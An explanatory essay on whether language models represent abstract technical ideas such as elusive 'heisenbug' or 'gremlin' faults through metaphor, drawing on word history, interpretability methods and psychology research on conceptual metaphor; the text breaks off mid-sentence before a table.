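# Do Language Models Represent Abstract Technical Concepts Through Metaphors?

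## What the question means

Some software faults appear irregularly, or disappear when a programmer tries to study them. For example, a server might stop about once a week for no visible reason, but run perfectly whenever the programmer turns on a tool to record the failure. Programmers call a fault like this a heisenbug, or say that the system has gremlins. *Elusive failure* is a plainer name that refers to neither the physicist Heisenberg nor a creature.

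Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict what comes next in a passage from enormous amounts of text, some of which is engineers talking this way. A model can explain an elusive failure, suggest causes for it, and call it a gremlin in an informal conversation. It is much less clear whether the model's calculations draw on what it learned from text about creatures, hiding and hunting, or whether the metaphor affects only its choice of word. Training can make such wording more common, as OpenAI found when its models began mentioning goblins, but that doesn't necessarily change how a model represents a fault.

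### Gremlins and heisenbugs

The gremlin came out of British aviation. The Wordorigins entry *gremlin* (2024) traces the word's first known appearance in print to a comic poem in the journal *Aeroplane* of 10 April 1929, where the gremlins are lower-ranking Royal Air Force officers who do most of the flying for little thanks. The mythical creature appears later, in *Women with Wings*, a 1938 book by the pilot Pauline Gower that Goranson's *Gremlins 1938* (2014) quotes at length. Gower's gremlins look for pilots who are lost or in bad weather and try to cut the aeroplane's wires with scissors. When the pilot shakes them off one wing, they attack the other, and then the tail. By March 1939 the *Daily Mail* had run a story about a squadron leader who blamed a crash on gremlins. Nobody knows where the word comes from.

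Language Log's *Gremlin* reproduces the *Oxford English Dictionary* entry for the word, whose earliest sense is a menial, followed by a sprite that causes mishaps to aircraft, and finally "an unexplained problem or fault". The final sense no longer refers to a creature, so someone could learn it without ever picturing one. A commenter under the post recalls that people in England in the 1960s and 1970s blamed gremlins for mysterious, intermittent trouble in household machines, and that blaming gremlins meant there was no point in trying to find out what had happened.

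*Heisenbug* is a pun on the name of Werner Heisenberg, the physicist who formulated the uncertainty principle. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay* (2004), Lindsay, a database designer at IBM, said he was present when the word was first defined as a problem that clearly occurs but goes away when someone looks for the cause. He gave no date, but a participant at a symposium on debugging was using the word in 1983. The earliest citation in the online dictionary Word Spy is a 1985 report by Jim Gray of Tandem Computers. Gray counted a fault as a heisenbug if the failed operation succeeded on a second try, whether or not anybody was looking. By that test, 131 of 132 software faults in the error logs of several dozen systems were heisenbugs. So the word has covered both irregular failures and failures that disappear under study more or less from the start.

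According to Lindsay, faults that disappear when someone tries to observe them are usually caused by parts of a program running at the same time or by accidents in how the program's data is arranged in memory. For example, a fault may occur only when one part of a program reaches a certain point before another part does. If a recording tool slows the first part enough to change the order, the fault stops. In Lindsay's experience, customers add to the difficulty because those whose system fails once a week will not crash it again so that an engineer can watch.

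Engineers use several metaphors for an elusive failure. *Gremlin* compares it to a malicious creature, and *heisenbug* to a physical measurement that disturbs what it measures. Engineers also talk about hunting it. *The Kollected Kode Vicious*, a column in ACM Queue, calls heisenbugs beasts, advises sneaking up on them, and describes the week that the columnist and another engineer spent with an oscilloscope before they had found and fixed one. Anyone who looks for "the metaphor" inside a model therefore has to say which one.

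### Source and target domains

A metaphor describes one thing, or helps someone understand it, in terms of another. Researchers call the thing being described the *target* and the thing used to describe it the *source* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A *source domain* is a concrete area, such as creatures or containers, and a *target domain* is the abstract area that the metaphor describes, such as software faults. A *conceptual metaphor* is a system of correspondences between the two domains. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson made the idea famous in 1980 by claiming that people use such systems to think as well as to talk.

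Communication is a standard example. *Mapping the brain's metaphor circuitry* (Lakoff, 2014) credits the linguist Michael Reddy with a mapping in which ideas are objects, language is a container, and communicating is sending the container to someone. This is why people talk about putting thoughts into words and call some words hollow. Reddy argued that people often take the mapping literally, and then it affects what they conclude. For example, someone who receives a parcel finds in it the object that the sender packed, so a misunderstanding looks like the speaker's fault, although in real conversation the listener has as much responsibility.

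A similar mapping works for the elusive failure. The creature corresponds to the fault, and the noise that frightens it off corresponds to the side effects of the recording tool. The trap corresponds to a *watchpoint*, a setting that stops the program when it reads or changes a chosen variable. The mapping also implies that the programmer should approach quietly, by choosing the tool that disturbs the program least. This advice is sound, but a programmer could reach it from the facts about timing without thinking of an animal, and presumably a language model could too. The advice would look the same either way, so answering the question requires evidence from inside the model.

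Computing has many such borrowings. A program *leaks* memory when it reserves some and never gives it back, although nothing flows anywhere. A *daemon* is a program that runs in the background without a user's attention. Fernando Corbató's group at MIT took the word in 1963 from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Two programs are in *deadlock* when each is waiting for the other to release something it needs. On Unix and similar operating systems, a *zombie* process has finished but still has an entry in the system's process table, because the *parent* process that started it has not yet read its result. Once the parent reads it, the system *reaps* the zombie. A process that outlives its parent is an *orphan*, and another process *adopts* it.

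Less colourful words work the same way. *metaphors in man pages* (jvns.ca, 2020) lists examples from Unix manuals, including empty strings, full caches, buffers that overflow and a directory that a program can get out of. Blackwell (2006), in *Metaphors we Program By*, studied the official documentation of the Java programming language more systematically, coding about 5,500 lines by hand and some 20,000 more with an automatic word count. He found the metaphors of space and shape that he had expected to dominate, but also program components described as acting, owning and trading data, obeying laws, advising one another, and having beliefs and intentions. The method was rough because, in the larger part, he classed each word mostly by its first dictionary definition, without reading the surrounding sentence. Also, no second person checked the coding.

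Blackwell also set aside standard jargon such as *string* and *stream* because writers and readers may no longer fully interpret it. The same doubt applies to every count of metaphorical words, since a count records how people talk, not what they have in mind. *Metaphor in computer science* (Colburn and Shute, 2008) adds a complication peculiar to the field, which creates its own subject matter. A queue of print jobs resembles a queue of people because an engineer built it to serve whoever came first. A model that represented both queues in the same way would simply be right about them. An elusive failure is a better test of metaphor than a queue because nobody designed it to resemble a gremlin.

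### Inside a language model

The methods for looking inside a model are easier to follow with one sentence in hand:

> The program fails about once a week, and never while we are recording what it does.

The sentence describes an elusive failure without *bug*, *debugger* or *trace*, each of which would smuggle in an insect or a trail.

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Program* is probably a single token. *Heisenbug* is rare and probably splits into several. If the last one is *bug*, the model's input includes the insect's name as well as part of Heisenberg's.

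Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a large model. This vector passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, and every layer adds something to it:

h′ = h + u

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, u is what the layer computes (partly from the vectors of earlier tokens), and h′ is the vector passed to the next layer. The running total is the *residual stream*. In the example, the total at the final *does* may include the fact that recording suppresses the failure, because some layer has brought it over from earlier words. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. All the numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*.

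A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which some property varies. A researcher can find a creature direction by averaging the activations for many sentences about animals and subtracting the average for many sentences about furniture. If d is that direction, scaled to length one, the dot product d·h gives the position of any activation vector h along it.

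A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. A common form is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability p. A researcher can train a probe to distinguish the animal sentences from the furniture sentences, then apply it to the description of the weekly failure, which mentions neither animals nor furniture.

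*Steering* means adding a direction d to the activations h while the model runs, h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. If a researcher adds the creature direction while the model explains the weekly failure, the explanation may repeatedly mention lairs and traps. The opposite operation, *ablation*, removes the component of the activations along that direction, h′ = h − (d·h)d. Ablation matters more here because it shows how well the model performs without the direction.

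*Activation patching* requires a second sentence that is as close as possible to the first: "The program fails about once a week, and also while we are recording what it does." The researcher runs the model on this second sentence, replaces its activations at one layer and one token with those from the first, and asks the model whether a recording would catch the failure. If the answer changes from yes to no, the copied activations contained something that determined the answer.

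With directions and probes, researchers can find only what they already had in mind. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to split activations into many parts without being given a list of topics. It rebuilds each vector as a sum, h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the amounts aᵢ are zero for any given token. Each part is a *feature*, a word that also covers single neurons and any other unit that responds to a recognisable kind of content. Suppose one feature is active in stories about foxes, fugitives and lost keys, and a researcher labels it "hiding". If the feature is also active for the weekly failure, the model may be treating these things alike, though the label is still the researcher's guess about what they have in common.

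### Four possible answers

*Source routing*, the strongest claim, is that the model's representation of the elusive failure contains source-domain content, about creatures or hunting, and that the computation depends on this content. The model would infer "use a less intrusive tool" from "fails only when nobody is recording" partly by using what it learned about animals that bolt when someone comes near.

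If the answer is *shared structure*, the model uses one more general representation for both the fox and the fault, such as "something that evades detection", which is specific to neither. Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar gave this kind of account of how people understand metaphors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "my job is a jail", which puts the job into an abstract category of unpleasantly confining places, of which a jail is a clear member.

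With *separate senses*, the model stores the technical meaning separately from the literal one, and the two are linked only by a shared word or a word association. The phrase *by and large* is a similar case for English speakers. Lakoff traces it to sailing ships, which sailed "by" when they kept close to the wind and "large" when they had it fully behind them. Speakers still use the phrase to mean "mostly" but no longer connect it with ships.

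*Wording only* means that the model selects the metaphor when it produces the text and doesn't use it to represent the concept. For example, the model might first represent a fault as intermittent, then write *gremlin* instead of *intermittent fault* because the conversation is informal.

More than one of these answers could be true of the same model. A model could store a word's senses separately and also choose its metaphors at a late stage. It could use shared structure for queues and separate senses for zombies, or carry information about creatures in its early layers and discard it by the middle ones. But for a single concept at a single stage, the answers lead to different predictions.

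| | Can a probe read creature content when no creature word appears? | Does removing that content damage reasoning about the fault? | What changes in a language that uses another metaphor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source routing | Yes, while the model reads and reasons | Yes | Content from the other source domain appears, unless the English metaphor carries over |
| Shared structure | Only the general part, such as evasion | Removing evasion does, for faults and foxes alike; removing the rest does not | Nothing much: the same general representation appears |
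| Separate senses | No, or faintly through word association | No, though the word *gremlin* may become harder to interpret | The link between words, but not the technical meaning |
| Wording only | Only when the model is about to write a metaphor | No, but metaphors become rarer | The choice of words |

Source routing and shared structure are the hardest pair to tell apart. A probe trained to distinguish foxes from furniture may have learned to detect evasion rather than animals, since foxes also hide. A better training set would include both foxes and cows as animals, and both parked cars and keys that keep going missing as objects, so that evasion doesn't predict the label. A second probe can learn to detect evasion from the same material, with animals balanced across its two classes. If the weekly failure scores high for evasion and low for animals, shared structure is the better account.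 A high animal score would favour source routing, but only if ablation then confirmed that the model depends on the animal content.

Comparing languages also has a limitation. Metaphors vary between languages. In Indonesian, for example, the seat of emotion is the liver, not the heart, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Japanese is a promising test for software faults because programmers there say *bagu*, a loan from English that is not the Japanese word for an insect. But a model that learned about software mainly from English may use the same internal representation whichever language it is reading. If insect-related content appeared in Japanese, it would fit source routing and a leftover association with the English word equally well. Its absence would be stronger evidence, at least against the idea that the concept depends on the insect.

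Information can also be present in a model without being used. A probe can probably detect from the activations whether a bug report uses British or American spelling, though the spelling may have no effect on the model's advice. Creature content could likewise be present but unused, since *gremlin* and *bug* occur near discussions of faults in the training text, and tracking likely next words helps a model predict text. Probes and features alone therefore cannot establish source routing, however clearly they show creature content.

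Steering does not settle the question either. If the creature direction brings lairs and traps into an explanation, it has changed the wording, which all four answers allow. A more informative test would measure whether the diagnosis gets better or worse. Ablation and patching come closer to this, but they can produce both false positives and false negatives. Removing any direction pushes the activations into a state that did not occur in training, so a drop in performance means little unless removing a random direction, or one for an unrelated topic, does less harm. A model may also hold the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy does no damage even though the model was using it.

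Nobody appears to have run these tests on a software fault. Existing studies cover everyday metaphors, in people and in models, and their findings may not extend to technical vocabulary. A model will have seen the exact definitions of *deadlock* and *zombie process* many times, which should favour technical senses separate from the everyday ones. An elusive software failure is more loosely defined and is discussed in more vivid language, and engineers still describe it as a beast. If associations with creatures affect how a model handles software, elusive failures are one of the likelier places to find that effect.

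## What studies of people show about metaphor and abstract thought

Psychologists and linguists have argued for more than forty years about whether people understand abstract things through concrete ones, and their positions resemble the four possible answers about language models. Their experiments concern everyday metaphors, such as those for time and crime, but the results are still useful, partly because the researchers made several mistakes that someone studying a model could repeat.

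### Metaphor and the body

In the 1980 book that set out conceptual metaphor theory, Lakoff and Johnson accepted that people experience many emotions and mental activities directly, but claimed that none of these "can be fully comprehended on their own terms". McGlone (2007) quotes this passage in *What is the explanatory value of a conceptual metaphor?* and distinguishes two roles that Lakoff and Johnson give to a metaphor such as *love is a journey*. The metaphor organises the concept of love in memory, and it helps people interpret sentences, such as one saying that a relationship has hit a dead end. A person or a language model could use journeys to interpret that sentence without having a concept of love built on journeys.

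Lakoff traces the mappings to everyday life. *Mapping the brain's metaphor circuitry* describes *primary metaphors*, which people acquire when two experiences keep occurring together. For example, people often have to go somewhere to get what they want, such as to the refrigerator for a cold beer, so they come to think of purposes as destinations. Children grow up in the same enclosed space as their relatives, so they learn to think of relationships as containers. Larger metaphors combine these primary ones. People think of love as a journey by treating the relationship as a vehicle, which contains two people and helps them reach shared goals.

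In the neural version of the theory, each primary metaphor is a physical link between brain regions. For example, Lakoff says in Edge's *Conceptual Metaphor* that *more is up* connects a region that handles quantity to one that handles verticality. The links run in one direction, which he attributes to the order in which neurons fire. When people reason metaphorically, they use the source domain's mechanisms to draw inferences and apply the results to the target domain. Lakoff says people learn hundreds of these links before they learn any metaphorical language.

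He proposes a common metaphor in which *events with causal effects are actions by a person*, and uses it to explain why people call storms vicious. If he is right, an engineer who blames a gremlin for the weekly crash is reusing what the brain does when it thinks about somebody acting on purpose. His proposal is the closest idea in human psychology to source routing, but it starts from bodily experience, which a model that learns only from text doesn't have.

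### Murphy's objection

In *On metaphoric representation* (1996), the psychologist Gregory Murphy distinguished a strong and a weak version of the theory that some concepts are metaphorical. In the strong version, people have no separate representation of an argument, only a set of references to war, so they consult what they know about war whenever they think about arguing. In the weak version, people represent arguments directly, with arguers and claims instead of soldiers and positions, but the war metaphor has influenced how they organise the concept.

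Murphy thought that the strong version was incoherent. In a passage that the linguist Kojiro Nabeshima reprints in *Cognition誌上におけるメタファー論争の顛末(1)* (2005), Murphy supposes that his concept of an argument really consists of pointers to war. He would then expect people who argue to wear uniforms, fire missiles, and pay reparations if they lose. A defender could answer that the pointers are only metaphorical, but then a person would have to work out which facts about war apply, and that requires already knowing what an argument is.

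Nobody can map anything onto a concept that doesn't yet exist. The gremlins in Pauline Gower's book carried scissors, so a programmer or model that understood elusive failures only as gremlins would expect scissors. One that doesn't expect them must have some knowledge of faults that isn't drawn from knowledge of creatures. Source routing is still possible, but the representation can't consist only of creature content.

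Murphy considered the weak version possible but poorly supported. He argued that the evidence was circular, because linguists inferred from phrases such as "he attacked my argument" that people think of arguments as war, and then offered more phrases of the same kind as confirmation. He also found it hard to see how conflicting metaphors could have shaped a single concept. If love is a journey, the lovers want to reach the same place, but if it is a commercial exchange, each wants the better deal.

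Lakoff answered the objection about missiles by saying that a metaphor transfers the source's structure only where it is consistent with the structure the target already has. Murphy replied that the target would then need enough structure of its own to rule out guns in arguments. A concept that detailed needs little structure from the source. Murphy preferred to say that the two domains are simply similar in structure. Inflation "rises" because the word *rise* has two related meanings, both involving an increase on some scale. A listener who knows that inflation can't physically move can work out which meaning the speaker intends.

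Murphy's alternative is similar to shared structure but not identical. A model could represent foxes and faults separately but in matching patterns, much as two cities can have the same street plan without having a street in common. A researcher who found the match might wrongly conclude that the model used one representation for both. Ablating the supposed common part would help to determine whether it did.

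Raymond Gibbs, another psychologist, replied in the same journal later that year. He rejected the assumption that the parts of a concept must fit together like a jigsaw puzzle. If people assemble concepts afresh for each situation, they can think of love as a journey on one occasion and as a transaction on another. He also argued that similarity doesn't explain why metaphors can't be reversed. For example, people describe love as a journey but don't describe journeys as love. He defended the bodily origin of metaphors such as *anger is heated fluid in a container*. Murphy, following Andrew Ortony, had pointed out that children know anger long before they know about hot liquids under pressure. Gibbs answered that people have felt containment from the start, through baths, rooms and their own stomachs.

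In 1997 Murphy called the jigsaw point Gibbs's strongest, but he still doubted that people could build one concept from radically different metaphors. A blog post, *The Murphy/Gibbs debate* (2011), also notes that Gibbs's idea of temporary concepts conflicts with what Lakoff and Johnson wrote elsewhere about a conceptual system in long-term memory. Nabeshima sides with metaphor theory but concedes that Gibbs didn't fully engage with Murphy's arguments.

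Gibbs's account fits a language model fairly well, because a model computes new activations for every text. It might use information about creatures when someone mentions a gremlin, but not when the same fault appears in a formal bug report. A researcher who tests only one kind of text could therefore get either result, depending on the kind chosen. But the model computes all of these activations with the same stored weights, so Murphy's question about what it has stored remains.

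McGlone proposes a test of the weak version that avoids circular reasoning. A researcher would find a metaphor in one culture's language, find a culture that uses a different metaphor for the same thing, and then show that the two groups also reason differently in a task without words. He judged that metaphor theorists had not got past the first step by 2007. The last step is hard to apply to a language model because nearly everything it does involves words, but researchers can examine its activations instead.

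McGlone also describes a study by Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly in which participants read an old British idiom, *the goose hangs high*, in a story that made it mean either success or failure. Once they had learned one meaning, they doubted that anybody could take the idiom the other way. Yet either meaning could be justified, success because high is good and failure because the goose was dead. Programmers' use of "gremlin" for a fault is just as easy to explain after the fact, and the explanation may have nothing to do with how anyone represents a fault.

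### How a mapping could work

Murphy complained that metaphor theorists had no precise model of the process. Dedre Gentner's *structure mapping*, a theory of analogy from 1983, comes much closer to one. In this theory, a metaphor is a match between two systems of relations. A person first *aligns* the two systems, then *projects* further information from the source (Gentner's "base") to the target.

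Applied to the elusive failure, the two systems could look like this:

causes(approaches(hunter, fox), vanishes(fox))

causes(records(programmer, fault), vanishes(fault))

The outer relation is the same in both lines, so the things inside it must match too. The fox corresponds to the fault and the hunter to the programmer. Each item may have only one partner. *Approaches* and *records* are different relations, but someone can restate both as "tries to observe", dropping whatever is specific to forests or computers. Suppose the person also knows that a fox stays put if the hunter approaches quietly. This fact is connected to the matched system, so the person can carry it over to programming as advice to use a less intrusive tool. The fox's red fur isn't carried over because it isn't connected to anything in the match.

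In *The Career of Metaphor*, Bowdle and Gentner describe a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that carries out these operations. It first finds every match between identical relations, including matches that contradict one another. It then groups the matches into consistent clusters and merges these, starting with the largest. Finally, it proposes inferences about the target. The program favours deep systems, in which some relations govern others, over longer lists of unconnected similarities.

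Structure mapping addresses many of Murphy's objections. It explains why describing argument as war doesn't lead people to think that arguments have uniforms, since uniforms play no part in the matched relations. It also requires the target to have some structure of its own, as Murphy argued, because there would otherwise be nothing to align. And it is consistent with metaphors working in only one direction. In an experiment by Phillip Wolff and Gentner, people accepted reversed metaphors as meaningful when they had to respond in under 1,200 milliseconds, but not when they had time to process the sentence fully. This result would be expected if people first align the two sides, treating them equally, and later project from one to the other.

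Glucksberg and Keysar's categorisation theory, in which a jail stands for unpleasantly confining situations, works less well for words that suggest many categories. For example, "A child is a snowflake" means that every child is unique, but "Youth is a snowflake" means that youth doesn't last. Bowdle and Gentner argue that a listener couldn't choose the right category from *snowflake* alone, and that it would be wasteful to generate all the possible categories and discard most of them. In their view, the listener compares the snowflake with the child directly, and the category is a by-product of that comparison.

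### New metaphors and familiar ones

This by-product is the basis of the *career of metaphor*, Bowdle and Gentner's proposal for reconciling the two theories. People understand a new metaphor by comparing source and target. If they meet the same source word with many different targets and interpret it the same way each time, they begin to store that interpretation as a second, more abstract meaning of the word. They can then place a new target in the category this meaning names, instead of comparing it with the source. *Roadblock*, for example, now means any obstacle to a goal as well as a barrier across a road.

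Bowdle and Gentner tested this by measuring which of two sentence forms people prefer. "An X is like a Y" has the form of a comparison, and "an X is a Y" has the form of a categorisation, so people should come to prefer the second form as a metaphor grows familiar. In their first experiment, 16 students at Northwestern University rated 32 figurative statements on a ten-point scale, where higher numbers meant a stronger preference for "is a" over "is like a". New metaphors averaged 2.81, almost the same as literal comparisons (2.72). Familiar ones averaged 4.35, higher but still far below literal categorisations such as "pepper is a spice" (8.99).

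The second experiment measured how long 32 students took to understand each statement:

| | "X is like a Y" | "X is a Y" |
|---|---|---|
| New metaphors | 2,871 ms | 3,245 ms |
| Familiar metaphors | 2,257 ms | 2,063 ms |

The theory predicts this reversal. The advantage of "is a" for familiar metaphors was statistically significant across participants but not across statements, so it may depend on which statements the experimenters chose. A separate group of raters also judged the new metaphors less apt than the familiar ones, but aptness didn't predict which form people understood faster. Bowdle and Gentner expected people to mention both things being compared ("both obsessions and tumours grow inside you") more often when explaining familiar similes than when explaining familiar metaphors, but people did so about equally often.

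In a third experiment, the researchers tried to speed up the process by which a metaphor becomes conventional. Forty-eight students read pairs of similes with the same source word, such as "an acrobat is like a butterfly" and "a figure skater is like a butterfly", and completed a third. After a 20-minute break, they rated on a ten-point scale whether they preferred "is a" or "is like a" in a new statement, such as "a ballerina is (like) a butterfly". Their preference for "is a" averaged 3.87, against 3.52 for source words they hadn't seen. Literal comparisons, such as "a moth is like a butterfly", had no reliable effect (3.62). The increase from similes was small, about a third of a point, but it took only three similes to produce.

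Sometimes people stop connecting a word's metaphorical meaning to its literal one. Bowdle and Gentner distinguish words like *culture*, where people know both the bacterial and the social meaning but no longer connect them, from words like *blockbuster*, where most people have never heard of the original meaning, a bomb that could destroy a city block. *Bug* is probably now like *culture*, since programmers know the word also means an insect but rarely think of one while fixing a program.

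The career of metaphor suggests that the four possible answers could describe stages in a word's history. A new comparison would involve something like source routing, a familiar one would use shared structure, and a dead one would have separate senses. A speaker goes through the first two stages in order, but the last change tends to take generations. A language model learns from text written at every stage, so it need not go through them in order during training. Still, the theory gives researchers a reason to test *bug* and *gremlin* separately, and to include a comparison that nobody has used before, such as comparing a fault to a shy lodger.

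Jamrozik, McQuire and colleagues (2015), in *Metaphor*, extend the idea from words to concepts. They accept Murphy's point that a metaphor needs something to map onto, and suggest that an abstract concept begins as a placeholder with very little content. They don't claim to know where the placeholder comes from. In their account, each metaphor then adds some inferences and restricts others, and the concept keeps what the metaphors have in common. If the sources are different enough, that will be mostly relations, and little about how anything looks or feels.

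The concept of an elusive failure could have developed this way, from the gremlin, the physical measurement behind *heisenbug* and the hunted animal. The three differ in their details, such as the gremlin's scissors, the measurement's particles and the animal's ears. With both the measurement and the animal, trying to observe the thing changes it, while the gremlin adds irregular mischief without a visible cause. Someone who learned the concept through all three would end up with shared structure, even though metaphors had helped to build it. Finding no creature content in the finished concept therefore wouldn't show that metaphor had played no part in its formation.

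Some evidence suggests that people suppress a word's literal meaning while they use its abstract one. Jamrozik and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had just read "my lawyer is a shark" took longer to confirm that sharks are good swimmers than people who had read a literal sentence about sharks. If models behave similarly, a probe for animals might respond more weakly to *shark* in a metaphor than in a literal sentence.

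### Time and crime

Lera Boroditsky's experiments on time are among the best evidence that a source domain can influence reasoning about a target. In a paper from 2000, participants answered questions about drawings in which either a person moved towards objects or the objects moved. They then read that next Wednesday's meeting had been moved forward two days, which can mean either Friday or Monday, and had to say when it would take place. About seven in ten gave the answer that matched the drawings, Friday if the person had been moving and Monday if the objects had. In a further experiment, thinking about space affected answers about time, but not the reverse.

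The effect has held up better than many others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that several studies have failed to reproduce the influence of physical sensations on judgement, such as the finding that people holding a warm cup judge others to be warmer. It cites a 2016 project in which Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated ten well-known studies, including the Wednesday question, with students at many universities. They found the Wednesday effect, but it was smaller than Boroditsky's.

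The meaning of the effect is less certain. *Forward* is a word for both space and time, and the drawings may just have made one reading of it easier to reach. In that case, two separate but strongly associated senses of the word would be enough to explain the effect. The one-way influence counts against a simple association, which should work in both directions, but it doesn't show that people need spatial concepts to think about time.

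In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether metaphors affect the policies people recommend. They gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. Some reports described crime as a beast preying on the city, and others as a virus infecting it. According to Jamrozik and colleagues' summary, people who read the beast version recommended catching and imprisoning criminals, while those who read the virus version were more likely to suggest investigating causes and "inoculating" the community. The share of people who proposed enforcement differed by somewhat less than twenty percentage points between the two groups. The difference disappeared when participants only supplied a synonym for *beast* or *virus* before reading a report without the metaphor, so having the word in mind was not enough to produce the effect.

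Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments published in 2014. They added a version of the report without a metaphor, removed other phrases that supported the beast or virus metaphor, and in two of the experiments asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the report. The metaphor made no difference. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever version people read, including the one without a metaphor.

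Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had changed since their first study, and that researchers needed to check again which policies people associated with a beast or a virus. They found the effect in two new experiments with updated materials. Their defence is reasonable, because a multiple-choice question can't detect a shift in opinion if its options no longer separate the two views. But an effect that needs such careful preparation is probably small, and it is a poor basis for a theory of concepts.

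Even a reliable effect could have several explanations. People who read about crime described as a beast may reason about it with their knowledge of animals, or they may infer how dangerous the writer thinks crime is. Similarly, if a model gives different debugging advice about a "gremlin" and an "intermittent fault", the reason may be that "gremlin" suggests an informal conversation with someone who has no debugger.

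### Looking for the body in the brain

Brain imaging comes closer to a direct test. Desai (2021) reasons in *Are metaphors embodied* that if conceptual metaphor theory is right, the brain should process "he grasped the idea" in much the same way as "he grasped the handle". If *grasp* has simply acquired a second meaning, the processing should resemble that of "he understood the idea".

Jamrozik and colleagues review mixed results. Some researchers found activity in the brain's motor areas when people read idiomatic uses of action verbs, but others found it only for literal uses. Texture metaphors such as "she had a rough day" produced more activity than "she had a bad day" in some areas that respond to texture, but not in the primary ones, which receive signals from the skin first. For taste metaphors such as "a sweet compliment", primary areas responded too. For motion metaphors such as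 "the man fell under her spell", activity mostly appeared next to the primary area for visual motion rather than in it.

Familiarity explains part of the disagreement. In a 2011 study by Rutvik Desai and colleagues, the primary motor areas responded less as sentences became more familiar, whether the action verbs were literal or metaphorical. Two years later, Desai's group found that an area involved in planning actions was most active for literal uses, then for metaphors, idioms and abstract sentences, in that order. This fits the career of metaphor hypothesis and suggests that an expression's bodily content fades as people get used to it.

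Most of the researchers in these studies identified an area's function from its location, without first checking in each participant that it responded to touch or movement. An area can also be active without contributing to comprehension, a weakness that applies equally to probes. Jamrozik and colleagues therefore call for studies of patients, or of people whose brain activity is disrupted with magnetic pulses, which are the human counterparts of ablation. In one early result they mention, patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, were slower than other people to understand both literal action sentences and idioms such as "the bank pulled the plug on the deal", but not sentences with abstract verbs. The disease also affects higher-order control of movement, so even this result doesn't show that people simulate pulling a plug.

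A well-known behavioural result has failed to replicate. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the *action-sentence compatibility effect*. People judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body, and responded faster when the movement matched the direction of the action in the sentence. Someone who reads that a friend has handed them a pen, for example, should be quicker to respond with a movement towards the body. The study found the effect even for sentences about telling someone a story, which fits the idea that people think of communication as sending an object. In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published a replication from 18 laboratories that had registered their methods in advance. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

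The failure weakens the claim that understanding a sentence automatically engages the body. It provides much less evidence about mappings between domains, because structure mapping doesn't require activity in the muscles or motor cortex. A person could align hunting with debugging and carry over a useful inference without such activity.

### Mappings in the vocabulary

Language contains a record of metaphors that people adopted long ago. Researchers at the University of Glasgow built a collection of them, Mapping Metaphor, from a historical thesaurus that sorts English words into 415 categories such as movement or weapons. *Diachronic Data Analysis Supports and Refines Conceptual Metaphor Theory* (2022) explains that a program first searched for words that appeared in more than one category. People then decided whether the overlap was metaphorical and recorded when the metaphorical meaning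 first appeared and, if it had died out, when it was last used.

Marie Teich, Wilmer Leal and Jürgen Jost of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences used metaphor data on this scale to study the whole network of transfers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Beyond words* (2025), they found many mappings from concrete topics to abstract ones, as conceptual metaphor theory predicts, but also new mappings between concrete areas. Metaphors were concentrated in two small groups of everyday topics, one concrete and one abstract. The concrete group both supplied and received metaphors, while the abstract group mostly received them.

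The categories are broader than the domains of metaphor theory, so the network can't show that people mapped hunting, specifically, onto debugging. The institute's announcement also presents the findings as confirmation that metaphors are cognitive structures, a claim open to Murphy's complaint about circular evidence. A dictionary's record that English speakers transferred a word from the body to the mind in a certain century doesn't show what a speaker thinks of when using the word today.

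This evidence matters differently for language models because they learn from text. A model can learn a regular pattern in vocabulary whatever the writers were thinking. If English often uses hunting words to discuss faults, a model can pick up the correspondence from those words and their contexts. The vocabulary alone doesn't show whether the correspondence affects how the model represents faults or only how it words things.

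### What a model could learn from text

The parts of these theories that depend on relations are the easiest to apply to language models. A model can learn from written descriptions that foxes run from noise, that suspects behave well when the police are watching, and that some faults disappear when a programmer turns on a debugger. It could align these cases with one another, or form a more general representation that covers all three. Whether it does is an empirical question, and asking a model to list the properties of an abstract concept, as psychologists ask people to do, can answer only part of it.

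In Lakoff's account, people learn to connect purposes with destinations through bodily experience, by walking to places to get things, before they learn metaphorical language. A model trained only on text has only the language to learn from. It may still connect *more* with *up*, since people write about prices that climb and stock markets that fall, but it would have learned the connection from the metaphors that Lakoff wanted to explain. Finding *more is up* in such a model would show that text is enough to teach the mapping, but not that the model learned it as people do or has anything like a feeling of height.

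Any creature content in a model's representation of an elusive failure would have to come from what people have written about creatures, such as that they hide, have intentions, and are scared away by noise. Much of this is already relational, and a model has less sensory detail to discard than a person does. A model may therefore represent the structure that creatures and elusive failures share more easily than an engineer who has tried to catch a mouse.

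## How models explain abstract concepts when asked

Psychologists sometimes study a concept by asking people what comes to mind when they hear its name. One set of instructions gives the example of answering *sympathy* with "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A researcher can give a language model the same instructions and compare its answers with people's. The answers show what kind of content the model produces when it isn't told which kind to give, but they don't show how it represents the concept.

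### The properties that models list

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two such studies with 21 models. Harpaintner and colleagues had run the first with people in 2018. In the repeat, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, and did this ten times. Another model then sorted the properties into four categories. For "sympathy", "hug" is *sensorimotor* (people can experience it with their senses), "friends" is *social*, "joy" is an *internal state*, and "sun" is a *verbal association*.

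Three of the strongest models mentioned emotions and other internal states less than half as often as people did, and gave far more verbal associations:

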